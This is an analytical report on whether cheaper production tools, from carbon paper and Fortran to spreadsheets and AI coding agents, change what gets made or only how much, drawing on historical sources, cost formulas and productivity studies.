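# Do cheaper production tools change what gets built, or only how much of it?

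## The question and how to answer it

A production tool is anything that makes a product cheaper or quicker to produce, such as a printing press, a spreadsheet, a compiler (a program that translates a programmer's instructions into machine code), or an AI system that writes software. When such a tool arrives, people usually make more of the product. Sometimes they also start making something different, which can't be detected by counting the units produced.

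The paperwork of American companies is a good example. Before about 1880 most firms were small, and their owners ran them by talking. In *Internal Communication Systems in American Business Structures*, JoAnne Yates (1985) studied the files of a railroad and two manufacturers. She found little writing inside small firms beyond account books and letters between partners. A manager who wanted more than a copy or two of an order had to pay a printer. By the end of the century a typist could make several copies at once with carbon paper, and many more with the mimeograph, an early duplicating machine.

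Yates found that "both the amount and the nature" of internal writing had changed, so offices were not just using the new machines to send out more of the same reports. Partners' letters had mixed subjects as different as drunken workers and competitive strategy. The memo developed from the letter, and Yates (1989), in *The Emergence of the Memo as a Managerial Genre*, explains it as a practical response to new management methods and new writing technology. History News Network's *The Secret History of Filing Cabinets*, a retelling of her work from memory, adds a mechanical reason. Clerks could file carbon copies by subject, so managers had to keep each document to one subject.

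In this report, the volume of output is the number of units people make, whatever their kind, and its composition is the mix. Composition can change in four ways, and the office files contain at least a trace of each. The kinds of thing can change, as when memos displace letters. The makers can change too: partners wrote the old letters, while department managers and staff offices such as the treasurer's wrote many of the new circulars. Purposes can shift. Account books had described what money came in and went out, and later managers wanted figures that would help them control costs and people. Finally, the spread of quality can widen or narrow, though the only hint of this in the files is the complaints of employees who thought the new instructions a waste of their time.

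These changes don't have to happen together. Amateurs with a good tool might make exactly what professionals made before, which would change who makes things but not what they make.

### When only volume changes

Suppose a project costs 100, with half spent on production and half on deciding what to make, checking it and getting it to people. If a tool makes production ten times cheaper, the project costs 50 + 5 = 55. In general, if s is the production share (the fraction of the original cost spent on production) and β is the speedup (how many times cheaper the tool makes production), the new cost is (1 − s) + s/β of the old one.

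How many more projects people want when the cost falls to 55 depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity wanted when the price falls by one percent. For a large fall the percentages compound, so the quantity is multiplied by the ratio of the old cost to the new, raised to the power of the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.5, a fall from 100 to 55 multiplies the quantity by about 2.45.

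If every kind of project has the same production share, cheaper tools cut costs by the same proportion everywhere. If demand is also equally elastic for every kind, people make 2.45 times as many of each, and the mix of projects stays the same. This is the benchmark for a pure volume effect.

The mix can change a lot even if only the first condition fails. Suppose two kinds of project each cost 100. Production is 80% of the cost of the first, which might be a small program for the maker's own use, and 20% of the cost of the second, which might be a program that needs regulatory approval and a sales force.

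| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before | 100 | 100 |
| Production share | 80% | 20% |
| Cost after production gets ten times cheaper | 28 | 82 |
| Growth in quantity at an elasticity of 1.5 | 6.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Share of output before | 50% | 50% |
| Share of output after | 83% | 17% |

In this example, tastes do not change, the tool is equally good at both sorts of production, and buyers respond to price in the same way in both markets. The whole shift therefore comes from the production shares. The example assumes that prices follow costs and that buyers of one kind do not switch to the other. If they did switch, the first kind would gain still more.

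The size of the shift depends on the elasticity and on whether we count projects or spending. After a tenfold speedup, the first kind makes up only 63% of projects at an elasticity of 0.5. At 1.5 it makes up 83% of projects but 63% of spending, because each one has become so cheap. A further speedup adds little. Even if production cost nothing, the two kinds would still cost 20 and 80, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the first would make up 89% of projects.

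### The marginal project

Average quality can change even when costs fall equally for every project. If five ideas would be worth 150, 120, 90, 60 and 30 to whoever carried them out, only the first two are worth doing at a cost of 100, and their average value is 135. At a cost of 50, the next two are also worth doing, and the average falls to 105. The idea worth 90 is a marginal project, meaning one that is just short of worth doing at the old cost but is worth doing at the new one.

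The maker is better off despite the lower average, earning 220 after costs instead of 70. But anyone who samples the output will find more mediocre work and might wrongly conclude that the tool has made people careless. The example also assumes that people can rank their ideas in advance. When they cannot, some of the extra projects turn out to be hits, which matters most for music and books.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", meaning something a person never did at the old cost but does in quantity at the new one. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps), only when the model behind it could produce a working app in one go. Earlier, smaller savings had not been enough. Months of work now took minutes, yet they judge the gain in value modest.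 He had built almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the work they took. This is one person's anecdote, but the inference is ordinary economics and applies to any tool that leads people to take on projects that were not worth doing before.

### Bottlenecks

A restaurant kitchen spends a tenth of its working time chopping and buys a machine that chops five times as fast. If every dish needs fixed amounts of chopping and stove time, the kitchen can serve at most 8.7% more food. The stove is now the bottleneck, the step that did not get faster and so limits the gain from faster chopping.

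A more flexible kitchen does better, because it can shift its menu from stews towards salads. The elasticity of substitution measures this flexibility, meaning how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, the scarce input limits output. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham 2026) gives the standard formula. If a task that takes a share s of time becomes β times faster, output is multiplied by ((1 − s) + s·β^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula gives the gains below for the kitchen, and the same model gives the time that cooks spend chopping afterwards.

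| Elasticity of substitution | Extra output | Time spent chopping afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipes) | 8.7% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| Unlimited (chopping can replace cooking entirely) | 400% | 100% |

The gain from the same machine therefore ranges from 9% to 400%, and it is larger the more the cooks can change what they make. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts the elasticity at 0.25 in software, where people review and release code after it is written. That is towards the fixed-recipe end of the range.

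Cunningham doubts that a single number works for very large savings. If someone learned to turn lead into gold, a small fall in the price of gold might change little. People would start making everyday things from gold only once it was cheap enough to compete with steel or bronze, and the effects of a small early price cut would not have predicted that.

### Telling the two outcomes apart

The obvious evidence is a count of each kind of output before and after the tool is introduced. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, gives an example of why the total alone is not enough. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (packaged changes to a program), an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up documents, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI,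 a productivity gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, the true gain is about 41%.

If the mix had stayed the same, the two time measures would have agreed, so a gap between them suggests that the mix changed. The gap can be very wide. When pull requests fall from five hours to one, METR's three figures become 67%, 124% and 200%.

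Counting output by kind depends on how the kinds are defined, and METR acknowledges that dividing work into tasks is highly subjective. If "report" is split into "summary" and "analysis", the counts may show a change in composition that a coarser list would hide. Historical counts also depend on which records survived. Yates warns that time and archivists' decisions had already shaped the files she read.

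Even a careful count does not establish that the tool caused the change. To test that, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a tool or policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts the best-known example, David Card and Alan Krueger's study of New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. They compared the change in fast-food employment there between February and November with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which they used as an estimate of what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase.

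The method carries over to composition. If analytical reports go from 20% to 50% of documents in firms that buy a tool, and from 20% to 35% in firms that do not, the estimated effect of the tool is 15 percentage points, and the other 15 would have come anyway. This assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool, which nobody can observe directly. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that trends that run parallel on one scale typically do not on another. If one firm writes 100 reports a year and another writes 10, and both grow by a fifth without a tool, comparing percentage growth shows no effect, but comparing counts shows 18 extra reports. Researchers who study the mix have to choose between counts, percentage growth and shares, and the choice can change the result.

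Unlike either of these methods, testimony can tell us about what people would have made otherwise. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported that some developers in its experiments attempted different types of task once they had AI agents, favouring those the AI did well. METR's survey that May therefore asked about value and speed separately, because METR (2026) expected extra tasks, not otherwise worth prioritising, to inflate the speed figures. People can be wrong about what they would have done. Cunningham suggests an experiment that relies less on their word. Each AI-assisted task would carry an artificial delay, such as a few minutes of on-screen puzzles, and the tasks people dropped first would be the marginal ones.

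The hardest problem is that new tools rarely spread without other changes happening at the same time. Carbon paper and the mimeograph spread while railroads and the telegraph were enlarging markets, firms were splitting into departments, and managers were adopting systematic methods that needed written reports. Yates treats these changes as causes of one another, which is probably right, so the memo is good evidence of a change in composition but weak evidence that the copying machine produced it. The same problem affects studies of software tools, because the computers that run them usually get cheaper in the same years. A comparison group removes that influence if cheaper computers reach both groups equally, but not if the firms that buy the new program are also the ones replacing their machines. One safeguard, which Demirer and colleagues use for AI coding tools, is to run the same comparison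 on tools without AI, where a large effect would suggest a flaw in the method.

### Jevons and the tons of coal

The classic claim about volume comes from *The Coal Question* (1865), in which the English economist William Stanley Jevons rejected the hope that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer as "wholly a confusion of ideas". The coal an industry burns is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one uses. If a blast furnace needs less coal to make the same iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron then falls, demand grows, and the extra furnaces burn more coal than the efficiency saves. Jevons wrote that in Scotland coal per ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former level while total coal consumption had risen tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

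Jevons also noticed the new uses. He expected cheaper power to bring in the steam-plough, which still hung "upon the verge of commercial possibility", and the pumping of sewage from towns out to the fields. The steam-plough was, in effect, a marginal project. But Jevons was worried about exhausting the mines, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether a ton of coal was burned in a plough or a furnace. In the same chapter, he divided coal use into about a third for homes and the rest for ironworks, factories, furnaces and machine shops. But he used the split to set household fires aside, and gave no estimate there of how the shares would change as engines improved. His conclusion is about total tonnage and leaves out changes in what the coal was used for.

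Even as a claim about volume, Jevons's coal argument holds only under certain conditions. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) reports that Keynes called it "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936, and largely agrees. Total coal use rises only if demand is elastic enough, and elasticity changes over time. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) followed American textiles, steel and cars over two centuries. Demand was highly elastic at first, so jobs grew along with productivity. Later, demand became satiated and further productivity gains cut employment.

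Programmers now make both arguments about their own trade. Addy Osmani makes the argument about volume in *The Efficiency Paradox*. Each step from assembly language to C, to Python and on to low-code tools was supposed to reduce the need for developers, he argues, but each led people to build more software. Geoffrey Litt makes the argument about composition in a passage that Willison (2025) posted on his weblog. If code became a hundred times cheaper, Litt argues, ready-made apps would matter less, and people would own tools they could alter instead of renting identical copies. A count of programs would partly test Osmani's claim, but testing Litt's would require a record of who made each program and for whom.

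## Compilers: Fortran and the cost of programming

Osmani's sequence of cheaper programming tools starts from assembly language, and programmers took the first big step away from it in the late 1950s. In April 1957 IBM sent customers Fortran, a compiler for the 704, its large computer for science and engineering. The Fortran team had estimated the cost of programming before starting, and a few customers measured it afterwards. Their figures make the speedup and the growth in work fairly easy to trace, but what people programmed is much less clear.

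### From formulas to machine instructions

The 704 could carry out only its own list of instructions, most of which did one simple thing to one number in a numbered storage cell. Arden, Best and colleagues (1957), in *Coding for the MIT-IBM 704 Computer*, teach beginners to add two numbers like this:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| CLA 199 | Clear the accumulator (the register where the machine does its sums) and copy in the number from cell 199 |
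| ADD 198 | Add the number from cell 198 |
| STO 200 | Store the result in cell 200 |

A Fortran programmer who wants the sum of two whole numbers writes K = I + J and leaves the choice of cells to the compiler. Longer formulas save more. Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, the paper that introduced the system in February 1957, give one root of a quadratic equation as a single statement:

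`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

Two asterisks mean "to the power of", and SQRTF takes a square root. The compiler turns this line into instructions much like those a careful programmer would have written. The instructions compute B/2 once, although it appears twice, and square it by multiplication because the general routine for powers is slower.

The programmer punched the statements onto cards, and the 704 ran the compiler, which read them. If any statements broke the rules of the language, the computer listed them. Otherwise it punched a second deck of cards with the machine instructions. IBM explained in its 1957 primer that the 704 responded only to this translated program, not to the Fortran statements.

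Before Fortran, nearly all programmers worked in machine code or in assembly language, which still takes one line per instruction but allows names in place of cell numbers. Easier systems existed, but they made programs run five or ten times slower. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that the team believed customers might reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. The team therefore spent much of its 18 person-years of work making the translated programs efficient. Computer time was so expensive that slower programs would have offset the savings in programmers' time.

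### What programming cost

In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus traces Fortran to "a basic problem of economics": writing and debugging a program already cost more than running it. According to his 1981 history, the programmers at a computer centre cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If the programmers and the computer each cost 100 and debugging takes half the computer's time, 150 of the 200 goes on getting programs to work, which matches Backus's upper figure of three-quarters. If debugging takes only a quarter of the computer's time, the share is 63%.

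The team's other estimates are similar. Backus and colleagues estimated that preparing a problem accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of solving it and more than 90% of the elapsed time. IBM's preliminary report on Fortran (1954) divided the cost into four roughly equal parts: working out how to solve the problem, staff time for coding and debugging, machine time for debugging, and running the finished program. A compiler does not help with the first part, so production, meaning coding and debugging, made up about half the cost on IBM's split.

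All of these numbers come from people who wanted to build the compiler or had just built it. Backus calculated his from average salaries and rental charges and did not give any centre's accounts. If the numbers are roughly right, they also limit how much a compiler could save. Even a perfect compiler could only halve the cost of solving a problem if production's share was one half, or cut it to a third if the share was two-thirds. In 1954 IBM promised savings near that limit, saying that Fortran should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called the team's early hopes about debugging hopelessly optimistic.

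### How large the speedup was

The team said it aimed to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the work they had been. In 1957 it showcased one job, for which a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote 47 statements in four hours. The 704 translated them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong answers, but he found the faulty statement by studying the output, corrected it, and got the right results. He estimated that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Assuming eight-hour days, his estimate means that Fortran made the writing six times faster.

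Backus and colleagues warned that an example chosen by a system's own developers is seldom a good measure, and this one looks flattering. It produced about 21 instructions per statement, whereas Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported an average of seven, excluding library routines. The team thought Fortran cut coding time on the first programs by a factor of 4 to 20, with the largest savings on loops and tables of numbers, but said this was hard to estimate accurately.

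Better evidence came from a customer, the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of staff and machine time for many jobs, some in assembly language and some in Fortran. According to its analysis, which Backus reported in 1958, a working instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as with assembly language. The compiler produced programs about as long as hand-written ones, so whole programs should have been cheaper by about the same proportion, unless the firm used Fortran for the easier jobs.

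Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, told a 1978 conference that coding effort at General Motors Research had fallen by a factor of five to ten, while the overall cost of a typical programming job had fallen by a factor of only 2.5. This is about what the cost formula in the previous section predicts. With a production share of three-quarters, a fivefold speedup leaves 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4 of the old cost, and with a share of two-thirds, a tenfold speedup leaves 0.33 + 0.07 = 0.4, so both reduce the cost by a factor of 2.5. The match may be partly luck, because Ryckman was adding up the costs of programming, compiling and debugging, while Backus's shares were fractions of a total that included running the finished program.

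### More programs, and more people writing them

IBM's 1954 report predicted that Fortran would change what people used computers for, as well as produce savings. It forecast more experiments with mathematical models and a much wider range of people using the 704.

Programmers took up the language quickly. In April 1958, a year after its release, a survey of 26 sites with 704s found that over half of them used Fortran for more than half of their problems. Many, particularly the newer sites, used it for 80% or more, and almost all used it for something. By that autumn about 60 sites had 66 machines between them, and Backus cited reports that Fortran was producing more than half of their machine instructions.

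Fortran won acceptance despite resistance. Backus describes the programmers of the early 1950s as a priesthood, hostile to plans to open their craft to others. JAN Lee, who chaired the 1978 session, admitted in *Transcript of Presentation* that he was still "steadfastly resisting" such languages in 1959. In *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, a former sceptic asked why so many people had given in, and Backus replied that it was mainly economics, except for those whose problems Fortran handled badly.

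These adoption figures measure how people wrote programs. Doing the same calculation in Fortran instead of assembly language would raise them as much as doing a new one, so they cannot show a change in the mix of programs.

Ryckman reported that Fortran made up 40% of the load on General Motors' 704 within eight months. Much of that was old assembly programs converted to Fortran, but a larger part came from groups outside the 15 to 20 full-time programmers. He estimated that the computer's workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if only the full-time programmers had been writing programs, in assembly language. He based this estimate on productivity measurements at the laboratory, not on a comparison with a laboratory that lacked Fortran.

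People who weren't programmers could use Fortran because it was quick to learn. One design goal, according to Backus, was to let engineers and scientists write their own programs, and by early 1957 the team had run courses of one to three days for people who had never programmed. Backus and Heising wrote in *FORTRAN* (1964) that the compiler had made the 704 directly accessible to a much larger group of users. IBM goes further and credits Fortran in its company history with opening computers "to nearly everybody else", which is hard to believe when only about 60 organisations had a 704.

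Scientists were also learning to program for other reasons. MIT's computation centre opened in July 1956, before Fortran was available, with a 704 that IBM supplied free. The centre's main aim was to increase the number of students and scientists who could use computers, and it served 25 other New England colleges and universities. Arden and colleagues wrote their notes for its two-week course, which taught machine instructions and assembly language.

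The US Navy's David Taylor Model Basin was still teaching mathematicians in much the same way in 1960. Its *Training Manual on Programming for the IBM 704* (Tibery, 1960) takes people with no experience of computers through 12 chapters on machine code, assembly language and related topics before a short final chapter on Fortran. So some scientists would have become programmers even without Fortran. Fortran probably persuaded many others, who would accept a few days of training but not several weeks.

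### Which problems people programmed

Most of the early Fortran programs did calculations that engineers and physicists already needed. Backus and colleagues list programs for reactor shielding, helicopter design, distillation and weather prediction, and one that played nim. At General Motors, the first programs solved equations, interpolated between known values and drew graphs of engineering results. By 1958, Backus could name users in all the main areas of scientific computation, but he didn't say how much of the work each area accounted for.

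The unusual programs are the best evidence of a change in what got built. Backus mentions a chess program by John McCarthy at MIT and a program by Herbert Gelernter and Nathaniel Rochester at IBM that would prove theorems in geometry. Some of the people writing such programs felt the task would be "virtually impossible" if they also had to deal with the complexities of machine coding. They expected the geometry program to need about 16,000 instructions, more than twice as many as the largest program the team had listed a year earlier.

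If they were right, these were marginal projects. But Backus names only four such non-numerical programs, and the programmers may have overestimated how much they needed Fortran. Ryckman gives some support from ordinary engineering work. He said programs at General Motors became larger and more complex until their costs could no longer be compared directly with those of the old ones.

Fortran saved more work on some programs than on others, which probably favoured the kinds of program people were already writing. Backus expected the geometry program to take 3,000 to 4,800 statements, or only three to five machine instructions per statement, compared with the average of seven. In 1964, Backus and Heising still considered Fortran unsuitable for large-scale business data processing. If a tool saves most on long formulas and loops over tables of numbers, the simple cost argument predicts a shift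 towards numerical work, which the 704's customers were already doing. Non-numerical projects may therefore have become more common without becoming a larger share of the total.

### Separately compiled subroutines

The first version of Fortran limited how large a program could usefully be, because any change, however small, meant recompiling the whole program. According to Backus and Heising, the compiler took about a minute to start and then produced roughly 100 instructions a minute. A program of 400 statements, at the average of seven instructions per statement, would have taken almost half an hour to compile after every correction. Ryckman said that testing usually became too expensive above 300 to 400 statements, and that on large programs the machine was likely to fail before finishing.

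Fortran II, which IBM released in spring 1958, let programmers split a program into subroutines and compile each one separately. A subroutine has a name and a list of inputs and outputs. CLEAR, one of Backus's examples, sets the first N numbers in a list to zero, and any other program can use it by writing CALL CLEAR with the list and the value of N. The compiler left the names of the required subroutines in each deck of cards, and a separate loading program connected them just before the run. Programmers could then correct one piece without recompiling the others, and several people could work on one job.

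Compiled subroutines also came out in the form the library needed, so adding one meant putting its cards in the library deck. Shared libraries were older than this: SHARE, the association of 704 users, was already circulating subroutines, and Arden and colleagues printed an index of them in 1957. Compiled subroutines should have let more people contribute, since an engineer who knew only Fortran could now write a routine for others to use. In 1958 SHARE made Fortran its second official language for exchanging programs, after its own assembly language, so members at least expected to swap Fortran code. None of these accounts gives the number of routines members contributed before and after the change.

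### Where assembly language survived

If Fortran produced just over half of the instructions for the 704s in autumn 1958, programmers were still writing nearly half in other ways. Part of the reason was habit, but Fortran was also a poor fit for some work, such as the compiler itself. McJones's *Assembly listing of transcription* reproduces the code of the Fortran II compiler, which was written in assembly language. IBM's programmers also used assembly language for most of OS/360, the company's main operating system of the 1960s.

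Fortran II made it easy to combine Fortran with assembly. Backus and Heising explain that a programmer could write the parts of a job that Fortran handled badly as assembly subroutines and call them from Fortran. Ryckman said that virtually all application programming at General Motors moved to Fortran after that. So the move to Fortran depended largely on the kind of software, and scientists and engineers switched much more than the people who wrote the systems their programs ran on.

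### Cheaper computers

Falling hardware costs would have increased the number of programs even without the compiler, as with most software tools. Backus argued that falling hardware costs would also make programming costs matter more. The table uses his upper estimate, in which programmers and the machine each cost 100 and debugging takes half of the machine's time. It assumes that the compiler cuts the cost of coding and debugging to a fifth, and it leaves out the cost of compiling.

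| | Programmers | Machine time for debugging | Machine time for running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Compiler only | 20 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Machine time ten times cheaper | 100 | 5 | 5 | 110 |
| Both | 20 | 1 | 5 | 26 |

The compiler cuts the total cost by a factor of 2.5 on the expensive machine and 4.2 on the cheap one. The reduction is larger on the cheap machine because production makes up 95% of the total there, compared with 75% on the expensive one. Backus was therefore right that cheaper hardware strengthened the case for a compiler. Because the compiler's effect depends on the price of the hardware, credit for the growth can't be divided neatly between them.

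Fortran first appeared on the 704, which did arithmetic on decimal fractions ten times faster than earlier machines could, so any comparison with the years before 1957 mixes the effects of Fortran and faster hardware. The 1958 survey found that sites differed in how much they used Fortran, which could be a starting point for a difference-in-differences study. But that study would need records of what each site computed before and after Fortran, and neither Backus nor Ryckman provides them.

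However, the two changes should have affected the mix of programs differently. Cheaper machine time mainly helps problems that need long computations, while cheaper programming mainly helps problems that are slow to program and quick to run, such as a calculation an engineer needs only once. The second group may have been important. Backus says he repeatedly urged IBM to make a fast compiler for debugging and short jobs, because the existing one took so long to optimize programs that would run very little.

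No source here gives the number of programs by field, author or size before and after Fortran. The evidence that Fortran changed who programmed is fairly good, although it relies heavily on Ryckman's recollections of one laboratory. The evidence that it changed which problems were worth programming is weaker, since it comes mainly from the accounts of a few people who were writing unusual programs and of Backus, who had led the project.

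## Spreadsheets: from adding up to asking what if

Two decades after Fortran opened programming to scientists at the 60 or so sites that had a 704, the electronic spreadsheet opened financial modelling to anyone with a desktop computer. Its early users told journalists what they had made before and after adopting it, so the change in their output is easier to see than with Fortran, even though nobody counted it.

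### From paper to the screen

A spreadsheet was once a large ruled sheet of paper. On a restaurant's sheet, each column might stand for a month and each row for wages, food, rent or bar takings, with totals at the edges. If the price of food rose, the accountant had to correct the food row, then each month's total, then every later figure that used those totals. For *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, a 2015 *Planet Money* radio report, Goldstein interviewed Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, who would rub out the old figures, re-add the columns, then add across the rows. One change could take him a day. Totals from several sheets often went into a larger master sheet, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, so a single correction could cause hours of further work.

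In 1978, Dan Bricklin was a former programmer studying at Harvard Business School. Levy (1984), a journalist who interviewed many early spreadsheet users, reports that Bricklin had to project the financial effects of one company buying another. At the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), Bricklin recalled writing a small program for a group exercise, but a friend with a programmable calculator got the answer first. Bricklin wanted to be able to change a number and see the result at once.

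Bricklin and his friend Bob Frankston began selling VisiCalc for the Apple II in October 1979. Its screen showed a grid with lettered columns and numbered rows, so every cell had a name. If B1 holds revenue of 1,000 and B2 holds costs of 800, the user can enter the formula B1 minus B2 in B3, which then shows 200. If costs rise to 850, the user changes B2, and the program recalculates B3 and every cell that depends on it.

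The user still had to choose the rows, find the figures and write the formulas. Lotus 1-2-3, released for the IBM PC in 1983, helped with presentation too. Power's *A Brief History of Spreadsheets* lists its main additions as charts, a database and macros, which replay a series of commands. Many accountants seem to have waited for Lotus before giving up their paper pads, since the Journal of Accountancy dates that change to Lotus and not to VisiCalc. Lotus took in $53 million in 1983 and $156 million in 1984.

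### An 80-fold speedup

Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, told Levy that a client might work out a billing procedure based on an interest rate of 15%, then ask what would happen at 18%. Before spreadsheets, Jackson had to redo the whole sheet with a hand calculator, and an employee checked each figure. He said he would work for 20 hours on what now took him 15 minutes. That is an 80-fold speedup, compared with the 4- to 20-fold speedup that the Fortran team claimed for coding.

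This is one satisfied customer's recollection, and it covers only the calculations. If Jackson also spent five hours talking to the client and collecting figures, the whole job fell from 25 hours to 5.25, a factor of 4.8.

The speedup also depends on how many versions of a table the client wants. Suppose each version takes a day on paper, as a change did for Sneider, while on a computer the first version takes two hours to set up and each change takes a minute.

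| Versions of the table | On paper | On a spreadsheet | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 2 hours | 4-fold |
| 5 | 40 hours | 2 hours 4 minutes | 19-fold |
| 15 | 120 hours | 2 hours 14 minutes | 54-fold |

The two hours and the one minute are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. The fifteenth version takes as long as the first on paper, but almost no time on a spreadsheet. An accountant who only needed one set of totals would gain something from VisiCalc, but someone comparing many possibilities would gain far more. The cost argument therefore predicts a shift from single sets of totals towards comparisons of scenarios.

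### What people calculated

Levy's interviews fit that prediction. Archie Barrett, who prepared figures for the House Armed Services Committee, said that before the spreadsheet "you barely had enough time to do the totals". Now he could ask what would happen if the army ordered more or fewer tanks. Sneider built a model for a client who was thinking of buying a $12 million artificial turf factory. In the model, they could add a production line, raise wages or change the mortgage rate and see the effect on the whole business. The client decided against the factory and started a business selling spreadsheet templates, which had barely had a market before.

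Reports also became more frequent. Executives who had made do with quarterly figures could get them monthly, weekly or even daily. Going from quarterly to daily means about 60 times as many reports, but if each one has the same rows and columns, only the volume has grown. The mix of what was produced changed where reports served a new purpose. A manager can use a daily inventory to decide what to order that afternoon, rather than just to review the last three months as she would with a quarterly one. Firms also began to record things they had overlooked, such as the performance of individual truck drivers.

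Some calculations replaced a manager's judgement. Frankston told Levy that people used to take a guess, but "Now they feel obligated to run the numbers." As calculations became easier to produce, people came to expect more of them. If every manager has to bring a forecast to the meeting, a company may produce thousands of forecasts that change no decisions. Levy describes a restaurant owner named Maxwell who ran 15 scenarios for a renovation. Even in the best one, he would earn nearly as much by putting his money in a money market fund. He dropped the renovation but kept the restaurant because he loved the work.

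People made other calculations to win arguments. Mitch Kapor, the founder of Lotus, knew of a venture capital firm that assumed people manipulated their spreadsheets, so it used a second model to adjust for this. A count of spreadsheets would include both models, although the second existed only to correct the first.

The people who built models changed as well. Before 1979, companies could run elaborate models only on mainframes, through their data-processing departments. When the chief financial officer of Connecticut Mutual, an insurance company, could not get the information he wanted from his experts, he took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for a weekend and produced it himself. Junior analysts could now write 50-page reports with charts without a secretary. People also used spreadsheets well beyond business. Goldstein mentions doctors who used them for anaesthesia calculations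 and a casino that used one to place its slot machines. Bricklin's mother, a school principal, kept track of students on hers for a couple of years before she noticed that it could calculate.

Levy chose people with good stories, and several of them, including Kapor and Frankston, made their living from spreadsheets. He gives no figures for how much of an accountant's work consisted of scenarios before and after spreadsheets. But his interviewees had done the same jobs with and without them, so they had a better basis for comparison than people guessing what they would have done without the tool. It is hard to doubt that the kind of output changed in accounting and corporate planning, but the size of the change is unknown.

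### Did spreadsheets help make the buyout boom?

A much larger claim is that the spreadsheet helped create the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, in which an investment firm bought a company mostly with borrowed money. *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2009) puts the typical debt at 60 to 90% of the price. The company has to earn enough to pay the interest, so the buyer needs to know how much debt the company can carry.

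Suppose a firm pays 100 for a company, borrows 80 of it at 12%, and expects the company to produce 12 a year in cash. Interest in the first year is 9.6, which leaves 2.4 to repay debt. In the second year, interest on the remaining 77.6 is 9.3, which leaves 2.7, and so on for each year of the forecast. At 15%, interest would take the whole 12 and the debt would never shrink. Each year depends on the one before, so changing the interest rate, price or cash forecast means recalculating the whole table. A banker who wants to test every combination of three values for each needs 27 tables.

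William Deringer, an MIT historian and former investment banking analyst, argues in the conference paper *VisiCalc* (2016) that bankers who could model many scenarios at once could imagine almost any corporation as a takeover target. In *Michael Milken's Spreadsheets* (2020), he lists three abilities that personal computers, and especially spreadsheets, strengthened in financiers: surveillance, valuation and imagination.

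Levy's interviews include modest versions of the first and third. Dick York, a property investor in California, used Lotus to track each building's cash flow and sold the buildings that weren't making money. Sneider's turf model let a client imagine running a factory he didn't own. On valuation, Deringer told Gizmodo that present value was important. Present value is what a future payment is worth today. At 5% interest, $100 due in 20 years is worth about $38 now. A calculator could handle a simple case, but a spreadsheet could apply the method to every year of a company's projected income.

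Michael Milken, the central figure in Deringer's article, built the market for junk bonds, which pay high interest because the companies that issue them have poor credit ratings. Many buyouts depended on these bonds. According to Wall Street lore, Milken once blamed the upheavals of the 1980s on VisiCalc. This is weak evidence that spreadsheets caused them, since Milken, who later pleaded guilty to securities and tax violations, had reason to shift the blame. Deringer told Gizmodo that people in technical fields often disown responsibility like this. Deringer's article also gives much of the credit to Milken's charisma, because people believed he had a vision beyond calculation. If investors bought the bonds because they trusted Milken, a rival with the same software could not have sold as many.

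Other causes probably mattered more. In *Is financial innovation market-driven or bank-driven?*, Sissoko (2024) uses banks' regulatory filings to argue that bank lending drove the boom. The largest American banks had lost heavily on loans to developing countries, and earnings from buyout loans helped them absorb the losses. Deregulation had exposed many companies to new competition, and the conglomerates of the 1960s had disappointed their shareholders, so there were many companies that a new owner might run better. Tax law favoured debt by letting companies deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable profits. It had done so for decades, though, so it can't explain the timing by itself.

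The end of the buyout boom offers a rough test. The junk-bond market crashed at the end of the 1980s, while spreadsheets went on spreading. In Kaplan and Strömberg's worldwide figures, buyouts of publicly traded companies fell from about $126 billion in 1985–89 to $13 billion in 1990–94, in 2007 dollars, and from 49% to 9% of the value of all buyouts. Cheap modelling was clearly not enough to keep large buyouts going when lenders withdrew.

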